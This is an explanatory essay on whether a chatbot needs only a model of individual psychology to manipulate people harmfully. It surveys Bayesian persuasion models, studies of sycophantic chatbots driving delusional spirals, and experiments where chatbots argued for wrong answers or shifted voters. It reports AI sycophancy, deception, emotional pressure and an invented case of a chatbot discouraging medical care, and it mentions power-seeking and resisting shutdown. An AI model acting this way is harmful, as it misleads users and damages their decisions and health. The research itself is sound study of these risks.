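# Is a model of individual psychology enough for AI systems to manipulate people harmfully?

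## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

An artificial intelligence (AI) system manipulates a person when it influences their beliefs or behaviour by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. Most research on this concerns chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This ability lets them converse about almost any topic. People consult chatbots about symptoms, savings and elections, and some treat them as companions. Researchers, regulators and the companies that make these systems want to know how often such conversations lead people to make decisions that harm them, and how.

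The claim is that, for some serious harms to one person or a small group, an AI system can raise the likelihood of the harm using only the conversation and a person-level model, with no society-level model. Many arguments about the dangers of AI depend on how well a system understands the world, and people who think the danger is remote point out that today's systems understand it poorly. Manipulation seems to be an exception, because talking one person into a bad decision may take little more than some grasp of how people respond.

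A person-level model is whatever lets a system anticipate how an individual will respond. A society-level model does the same for institutions, networks, markets or public opinion. The word "whatever" matters here. Nobody has to find a diagram of the user's mind inside the software. If training has left a chatbot with a habit of writing things that people like to hear, and the habit works on most people, then the habit counts. (A reader who thinks that a mere habit does not deserve the name "model" should find the claim more worrying, since harm would then take even less.)

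The word "some" makes the claim modest, because one well-documented type of harm would be enough to establish it. "Serious" harm means something like an untreated illness, a lost pension or a suicide, not a changed opinion on tax policy. "Raise the likelihood" implies a comparison with what would have happened if the person had never talked to the chatbot, which is hard to make.

### The argument about world models

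Yann LeCun has done much to popularise the opposing argument. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and left Meta in late 2025 to build a company, AMI Labs. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he compared current systems unfavourably with a house cat, which can remember, reason a little, plan ahead and form some internal picture of its physical surroundings. TechSpot reported that he also said in the interview that LLMs prove "you can manipulate language and not be smart." He meant this as reassurance, but one can also read it as a warning, since a system that manipulates language without being smart might manipulate people the same way.

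LeCun thinks today's AI lacks a "world model". Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reported that he wants systems that learn from reality, understand consequences, predict what happens next and choose their actions on that basis. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (October 2026) reported that he still dismissed the largest danger, human extinction.

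The argument is roughly that a system cannot bring about a catastrophe unless it can predict the effects of its actions, because it must find a course of action that leads there and keep to it despite obstacles. On this view, LLMs can only repeat what their training text suggests about causes and effects, so fear of them is premature.

LeCun still considers LLMs inherently unsafe, partly because nobody can guarantee that an agent running on one will avoid actions with unforeseen results. He said this in a 2026 interview, which the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported under the title *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, and mentioned coding agents that had wiped hard drives by mistake. The blanket rule "no accurate world model, no danger" is therefore stronger than the position of LeCun, its most famous supposed defender.

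*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, states the link between world models and danger more carefully. Its argument concerns systems with "strategic awareness", meaning that they plan with models broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could, for example, predict the results of resisting a shutdown roughly as well as a person could. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which sets out Carlsmith's premises, lists persuasion and manipulation separately, among the advanced skills that give power to whoever has them. In that argument, manipulation is one means of carrying out a plan that ends with humanity permanently disempowered.

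The claim about manipulation is compatible with Carlsmith's argument. A chatbot that talks one patient out of treatment has not disempowered anyone else, and a million such conversations would not amount to a strategy. The claim contradicts only the broader inference that a system without an accurate picture of the world cannot do serious harm.

*AI and World Models* (2026) holds that a proper world model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. On that definition, a model of individual psychology is already part of a world model, and the question becomes whether a system can use that part to manipulate people harmfully when the rest is poor. LeCun says that many LLMs, when asked whether to walk to a car wash a hundred metres away, recommend walking, even though the car has to come too. This kind of example suggests that a system can be good at one part and bad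 at another. It could make that mistake and still reliably produce the sentence that an anxious person wants to read.

### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat manipulation as a subset of persuasion. They divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through irresistible incentives, such as an imminent threat of physical harm. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Besides manipulation, it includes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

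El-Sayed and colleagues define output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. It must work by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to subvert or degrade the user's decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Someone who plays on a friend's emotions also manipulates her, without necessarily telling her anything untrue. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence for exercise while also shaming the client about his body.

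They also distinguish process harm, which is the wrong done to a person's reasoning or autonomy whatever the result, from outcome harm, which is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds. On this account, rational persuasion causes no process harm, though it can still cause outcome harm, as when good arguments for a healthier diet set off an eating disorder. Manipulation always involves process harm. Whether it also causes outcome harm depends on whether the person's belief or behaviour changes and whether the change goes against their interests (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*).

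The claim requires outcome harm. If process harm were enough, any chatbot that distorted a user's judgement with flattery would prove the claim by definition. The outcome harm must also result from manipulation, because an honest and accurate answer can lead to disaster too. Good evidence has to connect the manipulative process to the harmful outcome, and many studies measure only one of them.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most theories under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, and finds problems with each. If manipulation has to bypass reason entirely, little besides hypnosis qualifies. If it has to be hidden, guilt trips and nagging don't qualify, because their targets usually notice them. The trickery account, on which a manipulator induces a faulty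 belief, desire or emotion, fits Iago's treatment of Othello but not so easily a teenager who nags for a phone. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential but argues that it fails. Several philosophers have given up on a strict definition and treat manipulation as a cluster of features that cases share to varying degrees.

Which chatbots count as manipulative depends on the theory of manipulation used. A chatbot that makes a user unreasonably sure of himself by constantly agreeing with him seems to trick him, but it doesn't pressure him. A companion chatbot that acts hurt when users want to log off is pressuring them, even if it doesn't trick them.

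Intention is the harder problem for machines. If manipulation requires an intent to lead someone astray, perhaps no chatbot has ever manipulated anybody. Some philosophers accept a looser, "manipulation-like" category for technology. Michael Klenk doesn't require a plan, only disregard for whether an influence shows the target any real reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by what an output is likely to do, which avoids the question of intent, whereas Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing someone's reasoning. The looser reading suits the claim better, because damage to a user's judgement is no less harmful when nobody intended it.

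Chatbots could influence people without anyone intending it because of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users whether or not the users are right. One likely source is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the answers people prefer. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree even if its developers didn't intend it to.

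### What a chatbot would have to know

An invented case helps separate the kinds of knowledge involved. It resembles a hypothetical from El-Sayed and colleagues, in which a mental health chatbot discourages users from seeking professional help by always agreeing that nobody understands them.

Martin is sixty-three, lives alone and talks to a chatbot most evenings. For a month he has had chest pain when he climbs stairs. He mentions it to the chatbot and adds that doctors never listen. The chatbot replies that his frustration makes sense and that he knows his own body best. The subject comes up several more times, and the chatbot responds the same way each time. After three weeks, he has stopped thinking about an appointment.

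A generic model of people would cover most of this. People in general, not just Martin, warm to whoever agrees with them, and like to hear that they can wait when they are frightened. A person-specific model would add, for example, that his wife died after a late diagnosis. He let this slip on the second evening, and a cleverer chatbot could bring it up whenever he wavered. Subject knowledge is separate from both models. One example is the medical fact that chest pain often comes from a strained muscle or heartburn, which Martin might find more persuasive than any amount of sympathy.

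Society-level knowledge includes things like whether the clinic follows up with patients who miss check-ups, or how a health ministry reacts when attendance falls. The chatbot doesn't need it to influence Martin in his kitchen. Someone who wanted to keep a whole country away from its heart clinics would need a lot of it, because newspapers, doctors' organisations and officials would all respond.

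If chatbots change minds mainly by supplying facts, then the claim that a model of psychology is enough is strictly false, because the system also needs subject knowledge, even though it needs no model of society. In Martin's case, agreement alone could be enough because he already had the dangerous idea. A fraudulent investment scheme would probably take more subject knowledge.

### Enough knowledge, and enough of everything else

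The claim is that a person-level model is sufficient, not that it is necessary. A factual error made without any insight into the user may still harm them, for example if they follow an incorrect treatment plan and miss effective care. The claim also doesn't require person-specific knowledge, since the generic part of the model may be enough.

Knowing enough about a person to manipulate them is also not sufficient to harm them. Even if the chatbot knew as much about Martin as a skilled manipulator would, no harm would follow if he used it once a month to convert recipes, or if his daughter drove him to the clinic on Saturday. Harm also requires access, trust, time and a person who is susceptible at that moment. El-Sayed and colleagues list youth, some mental health conditions, loneliness, poverty and limited knowledge of the subject among the things that can make people easier to sway, along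 with the timing of the message. Chatbots meet some of the other conditions. They adjust to each reply, long exchanges allow them to influence people in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what they write.

A sceptic may object that this makes the claim rather thin, since almost anything is sufficient once enough other conditions are met. The objection has some force, but it would be stronger if those conditions were rare or if a system needed a model of society to bring them about. Martin opened the conversation himself, and a service with a great many users will encounter lonely and sick people without looking for them. The opposing argument is that a system's ignorance of society prevents it from manipulating people harmfully, so the claim holds if that ignorance is not an obstacle.

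### How each kind of evidence bears on it

Every working LLM has some knowledge of society, because its training text is full of elections, markets and hospital waiting lists. Researchers therefore cannot compare a chatbot that has a society-level model with an otherwise identical one that has none. They have to work out whether a given case of influence drew on such knowledge or has a simpler explanation.

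Researchers can build a formal model that leaves society out entirely and prove what follows from its assumptions, as in recent work on an ideally rational user who slides into a false belief. The proof cannot establish that real people and chatbots fit those assumptions. Experiments can isolate causes by assigning people to conditions at random, but researchers cannot ethically induce serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief and small commitments of money instead. Records of ordinary use show how often chatbots flatter, mislead or discourage users, but seldom what those users did afterwards or would have done anyway. Case reports and lawsuits describe the most serious outcomes in detail, but they cannot establish how common those outcomes are, and they rarely separate the chatbot's contribution from that of an illness or crisis already under way.

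## Formal models of one speaker and one listener

A formal model of persuasion reduces a conversation to a few quantities, such as what the listener believes, what the speaker can tell her and how she changes her mind. The modeller has to specify everything the speaker knows, so a reader can check whether any of it is about society.

These models usually assume a listener who follows Bayes' rule. She gives each claim a probability, then revises it by comparing how likely new evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is 3 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds. Real people don't reason this neatly, but the assumption is useful because it rules out faulty reasoning as the cause of the listener's mistakes.

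### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a speaker can gain by persuading a listener who reasons perfectly and knows what the speaker is trying to do. In their example, a judge has to convict or acquit a defendant. She considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness), but he must by law report the full result honestly.

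Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that makes 30 correct "guilty" results and 30 mistaken ones. A judge who sees a "guilty" result therefore thinks guilt is 50% likely, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty.

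She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but this doesn't help her. If she ignored the results and acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. If she follows them, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones, so she is again right in 70. The people harmed are the 30 innocent defendants she convicts.

Bayes' rule does limit the prosecutor, because the judge's beliefs over all 100 cases must average the 30% she started with. She ends at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, so a speaker can produce any distribution of beliefs that keeps the listener's average the same. He gains from doing so whenever she would not already do what he wants and a slight change in her belief would not change her action. Many medical decisions are like this. A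 patient either keeps an appointment or cancels it, and small doubts make no difference until together they are enough to make her cancel.

The prosecutor needs to know the judge's starting belief that the defendant is guilty and the certainty she requires to convict. His best conviction rate is the first divided by the second, so a starting belief of 30% and a required certainty of 50% give a rate of 60%. If she required 80% certainty, he could get at most 37.5%, and an investigation designed for a judge who requires 50% would get him no convictions. Matthew Robertson found a similar sensitivity to the judge's psychology when he modelled a judge for whom a wrongful conviction weighs more than a just verdict. The prosecutor can benefit even if her aversion to wrongful convictions is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced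 prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting belief and knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants.

It is doubtful that the prosecutor manipulates the judge, since he reports honestly and she reasons perfectly. Unlike him, a chatbot has no duty to report honestly. The theory also treats persuasion purely as a choice of information. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which uses the theory to test and train language models, points out that wording can shift beliefs or preferences too. The finding that still applies to chatbots is that a listener can know exactly how a speaker selects his evidence and still do what the speaker wants.

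### A bot that agrees

Unlike the prosecutor, a sycophantic chatbot may have no aim or plan. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation with such a bot to explain delusional spirals, in which a user grows increasingly confident of a false belief over a long exchange. This reportedly happened to Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks.

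Their user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in line with her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts about vaccines, like two headlines from the day's news. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
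3. The bot picks its reply. In a sycophantic round, it makes whichever claim would most raise the user's belief in what she has just said, whether or not the claim is true. In an impartial round, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it correctly.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous and talks with a bot for 100 rounds. They vary the share of rounds in which the bot is sycophantic from zero to 100%, in steps of ten points, and run 10,000 conversations at each setting. A conversation counts as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which represents the point at which she might cancel a vaccination. In the basic version, the user is naive, meaning she assumes the bot is impartial in every round.

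A fact that counts against vaccines would turn up with probability 3/5 if they were dangerous and 2/5 if they were safe, so each such message multiplies the naive user's odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. Each message in favour of vaccines divides those odds by 1.5. The total change in her odds therefore depends only on the number of messages against vaccines minus the number for them.

| Net messages against vaccines | Odds that they are dangerous | User's confidence |
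|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

Twelve net messages take her past 99%, and a conversation of 100 rounds is easily long enough for that. With an impartial bot, the chance of ever reaching twelve net misleading facts is 2/3 to the twelfth power, or just under 0.8%, however long she talks, because the facts more often support the truth.

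Sycophancy changes this by making the replies depend on her remarks. Suppose the bot is sycophantic in every round. At first she is equally likely to voice either opinion. After four net messages against vaccines, she calls them dangerous 84% of the time, and each time she does, the bot gives her another reason to think so. Her first few remarks, which are more or less random, largely determine what she comes to believe. Half of the simulated users end up convinced of the falsehood and the other half of the truth.

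Even when only one round in ten was sycophantic, Chandra and colleagues found significantly more catastrophic spirals than with an impartial bot. To check that agreement was responsible, and not just false claims, they also simulated a bot that makes up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but the sycophantic bot misled significantly more at every rate above zero.

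### True facts and warnings

A developer might respond by stopping the bot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues test this with a "factual" sycophant, which must report one of the two facts it has drawn but still picks the one that suits the user. The restriction lowers the rate of catastrophic spirals but doesn't eliminate them, and the rate still rises with sycophancy.

The reason is that when the user says vaccines are dangerous, an impartial bot gives her a fact on her side 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts is on her side, which happens 64% of the time. Once she voices only the false belief, a bot that is sycophantic in more than about 42% of rounds will confirm it more often than not, using only true statements. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimated sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025. A real chatbot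 would also have far more than two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find at least one on her side 99% of the time.

The other remedy is to warn the user that the bot may be sycophantic. This "informed" user doesn't know how often it is, so she estimates the rate during the conversation while also judging whether vaccines are safe. If the bot is nearly always sycophantic, she notices that the facts it presents match what she has said and discounts them, so her belief stays near 50%. At moderate rates, she sometimes fails to notice in time. Catastrophic spirals remain significantly more common than with an impartial bot when 10% to 50% of rounds are sycophantic, and they become rarer from 60% upwards.

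These effects are small, though. The trade publication PPC Land noted that the chart for informed users has an axis ending at 1.5%, whereas the axis for naive users runs to 60%. The effects are small because a Bayesian reasoner whose assumptions about her source are correct can't often be very sure of something false. The beliefs she holds with 99% confidence have to be right about 99% of the time. For a user who starts at even odds, this limits catastrophic spirals to about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the rates of sycophancy that she thought possible. Bayes' rule puts the same kind of limit on the prosecutor. The naive user lacks this protection because her assumptions about the bot are wrong.

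Even when the user is informed and the bot is restricted to facts, spirals are more common than with an impartial bot at sycophancy rates of 20% or more. Against an informed user, the factual bot is more effective at causing spirals than the one that invents things. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the user finds selected facts harder to detect than invented ones.

They argue, correctly, that a small increase still matters when a service has a billion users. They also describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This is less convincing, because the naive user calculates perfectly but is wrong about her source and gives each of a hundred messages in a row its full weight. A real person who half listens, or who never trusted the chatbot much, could resist better. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers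 formally prove* objects more generally that a yes-or-no question and an ideal reasoner are far from real conditions, so the model makes a mechanism plausible but cannot show how often it operates.

### What the bot has to know

The only information the bot needs about this particular user is the opinion she has just stated. It doesn't need her history, her fears or a record of the previous round. To pick the reply that raises her belief the most, it also needs to predict how she will update. Every user in the simulation becomes more confident of an opinion when she receives evidence for it, so the bot can make this prediction from a generic model of people.

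The sycophant also needs some subject knowledge. It has to recognise which facts favour which side, although it need not know whether vaccines are safe. The factual sycophant must have real facts to select from, while the version that invents claims only has to know what would sound like support.

No variable in the equations describes an institution, a network, a market or public opinion. The user's question may well concern society, as a question about the safety of a vaccination programme partly does, but the bot never predicts how anyone else will react, and it predicts her own behaviour at most one message ahead. Chandra and colleagues stress that the bot has no goal of convincing her of anything and only validates what she says in each round, with the spiral as a by-product. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a later model by Gallacher lets the bot's sycophancy vary with the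 user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral and can produce sycophancy that nobody designed into the bot. The only additional information that version needs about the user is whether she liked the reply.

The prosecutor is aiming at a particular verdict, so he loses everything if he misjudges how certain the judge has to be to convict. A sycophantic bot doesn't aim at any particular belief, so it doesn't need to know the user's threshold for action. But it also has no control over which users it misleads or what they come to believe. The model therefore supports the weakest form of the claim about manipulation, that harm can occur without intent. It offers little evidence about a system that aims to get one particular person to do one particular thing.

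### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model and then tested it on people. In their model, a user has seen some data and is considering several possible explanations. She picks one according to how likely she finds it and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one draws its example from the world as it would be if her guess were right. If she treats this example as independent evidence, she becomes more confident in her guess, although the example gives her no new information about reality.

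A population of such users provably learns nothing on average. Suppose that each of a hundred people considers an explanation 30% likely. About thirty will name it and receive support for it, while the rest will name something else and receive support for that. The group's average probability for the explanation is still 30% afterwards, but each person drifts towards certainty about something. The users' only mistake is to believe that the chatbot draws its examples from the real world. The model doesn't assume any confirmation bias or wishful thinking.

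Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and gave them a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another sequence. For someone who had guessed "going up by two", 8-10-12 would fit the guess, while 2-8-14 would contradict it but still fit the real rule. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots with different instructions.

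| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

Participants who used the default chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. Participants who received random sequences found it five times as often. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule. That is no worse than the default result, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the tone.

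Some of the evidence is weaker than the main figures suggest. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting chatbots was not statistically significant, and the comparison between default and random sequences was exploratory. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of the confirming group. The default chatbot raised confidence by only about five points. The large difference between the default and random groups comes from the random group, whose confidence fell sharply, as it should have for the many participants who had guessed wrong. This means the default chatbot mainly kept people from discovering their mistake.

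The experiment supports the model on the point most relevant here, because the chatbot had no information about the participants except their guesses and didn't need a model of society. It did have the answer to the puzzle. But a typical participant spent 5.4 minutes on the study and was paid $1.10, and the rule had no bearing on participants' health or savings. Batista and Griffiths say they can't tell whether deep-seated beliefs would be harder to move, or easier because developers train chatbots to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

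### Outside evidence and measured influence

In the equations, the bot doesn't need to know anything about society, which supports the claim that a model of individual psychology is enough for manipulation. But the user has no friends, doctor or newspaper, and for 100 rounds all her evidence comes from the bot, which makes the claim much easier to prove.

A single conversation with an outsider could greatly weaken a false belief. Take a naive user who has received twelve more messages against vaccines than for them and then speaks to her doctor. Suppose she considers the doctor's reassurance a hundred times more likely if vaccines are safe than if they are dangerous. Her odds that vaccines are dangerous fall from about 130 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, so her confidence falls from 99% to 56%. His daughter might have the same effect on Martin, the man with chest pain. Whether the correction lasts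 depends on how much the user trusts the outsider and on what she does next, since another evening with the chatbot could start the process again. People who confide in a chatbot every night may also have fewer outsiders to ask, so the assumption that users hear only from the chatbot may be more accurate for them than for others.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models how a user might recover. It represents her belief by the logarithm of its odds, *x*, which is zero when she is undecided. If she has no initial leaning, *x* changes at the rate *ax* − 2*r* sinh *x*. The first term pushes her further in the direction she already leans. Its strength, *a*, is the product of how much the assistant echoes her and how much she likes flattery, so it disappears if either is zero. The second term pulls her back towards the middle, where *r* is the rate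 at which she switches between the two views on her own and sinh *x* grows very fast in size as *x* moves away from zero. She returns to the middle if *a* is below 2*r*, but if *a* is higher, the middle is unstable and she settles at one extreme or the other.

In this model, strong and authentic evidence can correct a listener's false belief even after she has settled on it. But the evidence still reaches her only through sources that the assistant cites. If the assistant picks sources to suit her, they strengthen the feedback loop, as with the factual sycophant.

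The numbers in these models are also assumed rather than measured. Chandra and colleagues call theirs arbitrary but plausible and report that the pattern of results doesn't depend strongly on them. The absolute rates do depend on them. A user who starts undecided needs 12 net messages to reach 99% confidence that vaccines are unsafe, while a user who starts 90% sure that they are safe needs 17. If the facts are less informative, with chances of 55% and 45% instead of 60% and 40%, the undecided user needs 23.

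In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) estimated the influence from real conversations. They collected chat logs, totalling 390,447 messages, from nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and used a language model to label each message that endorsed a delusion. They fitted a statistical model in which every such message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with time. The model fit significantly better when it included an influence of the chatbot on the user.

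Chandra and colleagues assume that a naive Bayesian user never forgets, so every message counts in full for the rest of the conversation. In the estimates from the logs, however, a chatbot's delusional message lost half its direct influence on the user in less than one of the user's own turns. The users' influence on the chatbot was stronger at first but faded even faster. The delusions lasted over long stretches mainly because the chatbot influenced itself, since a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it. A loop of this kind might survive even if the user does not accumulate evidence as the Bayesian models require.

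The logs record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. Most participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the estimates may not apply to ordinary users. Mehta and colleagues also acknowledge that the order of messages doesn't prove that one caused another. A worsening illness could make a user's messages more delusional whatever the chatbot said.

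## Experiments on persuasion in a single conversation

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers ask people for an opinion, randomly assign them to talk with a persuasive chatbot or to a control condition, and then ask again. In the main experiments of this kind, the chatbot has a brief conversation with each person and starts with little or no information about them. These experiments therefore test how well a chatbot can persuade people without detailed information about them.

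### How far a few minutes move people

In an early example, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that dialogues with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories, including faked moon landings and vaccine plots. Believers in such theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, cite this study as typical of a field that has mostly studied persuasion towards the truth. They tested persuasion both towards and away from the truth, with money at stake.

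Of the 1,242 people recruited online, 888 took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and earned money for correct answers. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted during the quiz with a partner, who was either one of the other 354 recruits or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM made by Anthropic. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

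People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. A second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3 and included questions about finance and conspiracies, found a similar drop, from 75.3% to 57.8%. Arguing for a wrong answer fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation about as well as anything a laboratory could ethically test. The deception made the quiz takers earn less, though the amounts were small, and the system needed no information about how anyone outside the chat would react.

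Elections are a harder test, because many voters have already made up their minds. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 participants each talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew that it would try to persuade them. The researchers told the chatbot to be positive and respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the participant's views. It also fitted its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences, so it had a little information about each person.

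Three rounds of messages with a chatbot increased support for the candidate it argued for by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that this is more than the average political advertisement achieves. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects exceeded ten points, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions about the measure.

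In the review file for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee objected that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has not conceded much. Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, which partly answers the objection.

| Election | Chatbot's candidate | Gain in intended votes, compared with the rival chatbot (percentage points) |
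|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of either one alone. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved participants 2.1 points toward Harris from their earlier answers, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved them 1.4 points toward Trump. None of the experiments measured actual votes.

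### Chatbots against people

In the quiz experiment, participants chose the answer that Claude recommended 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, who earned money when they succeeded. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the truth and 10.3 when it argued for a falsehood. DeepSeek had a significant lead when it argued for a falsehood, but not overall. The human persuaders were not very demanding opponents, though, because they were ordinary online workers whose chats averaged 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude.

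In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

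The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier experiment. The published description of these instructions does not mention a profile of the participant. On average, the models moved opinions about 13 points further than the control conversation did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
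|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four elimination rounds. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. No individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of humans.

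Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness improved by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving to Save the Children is hardly harmful, but the experiment shows that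 a chatbot can get people to give away money, not just change their opinions.

### Speed and quantity

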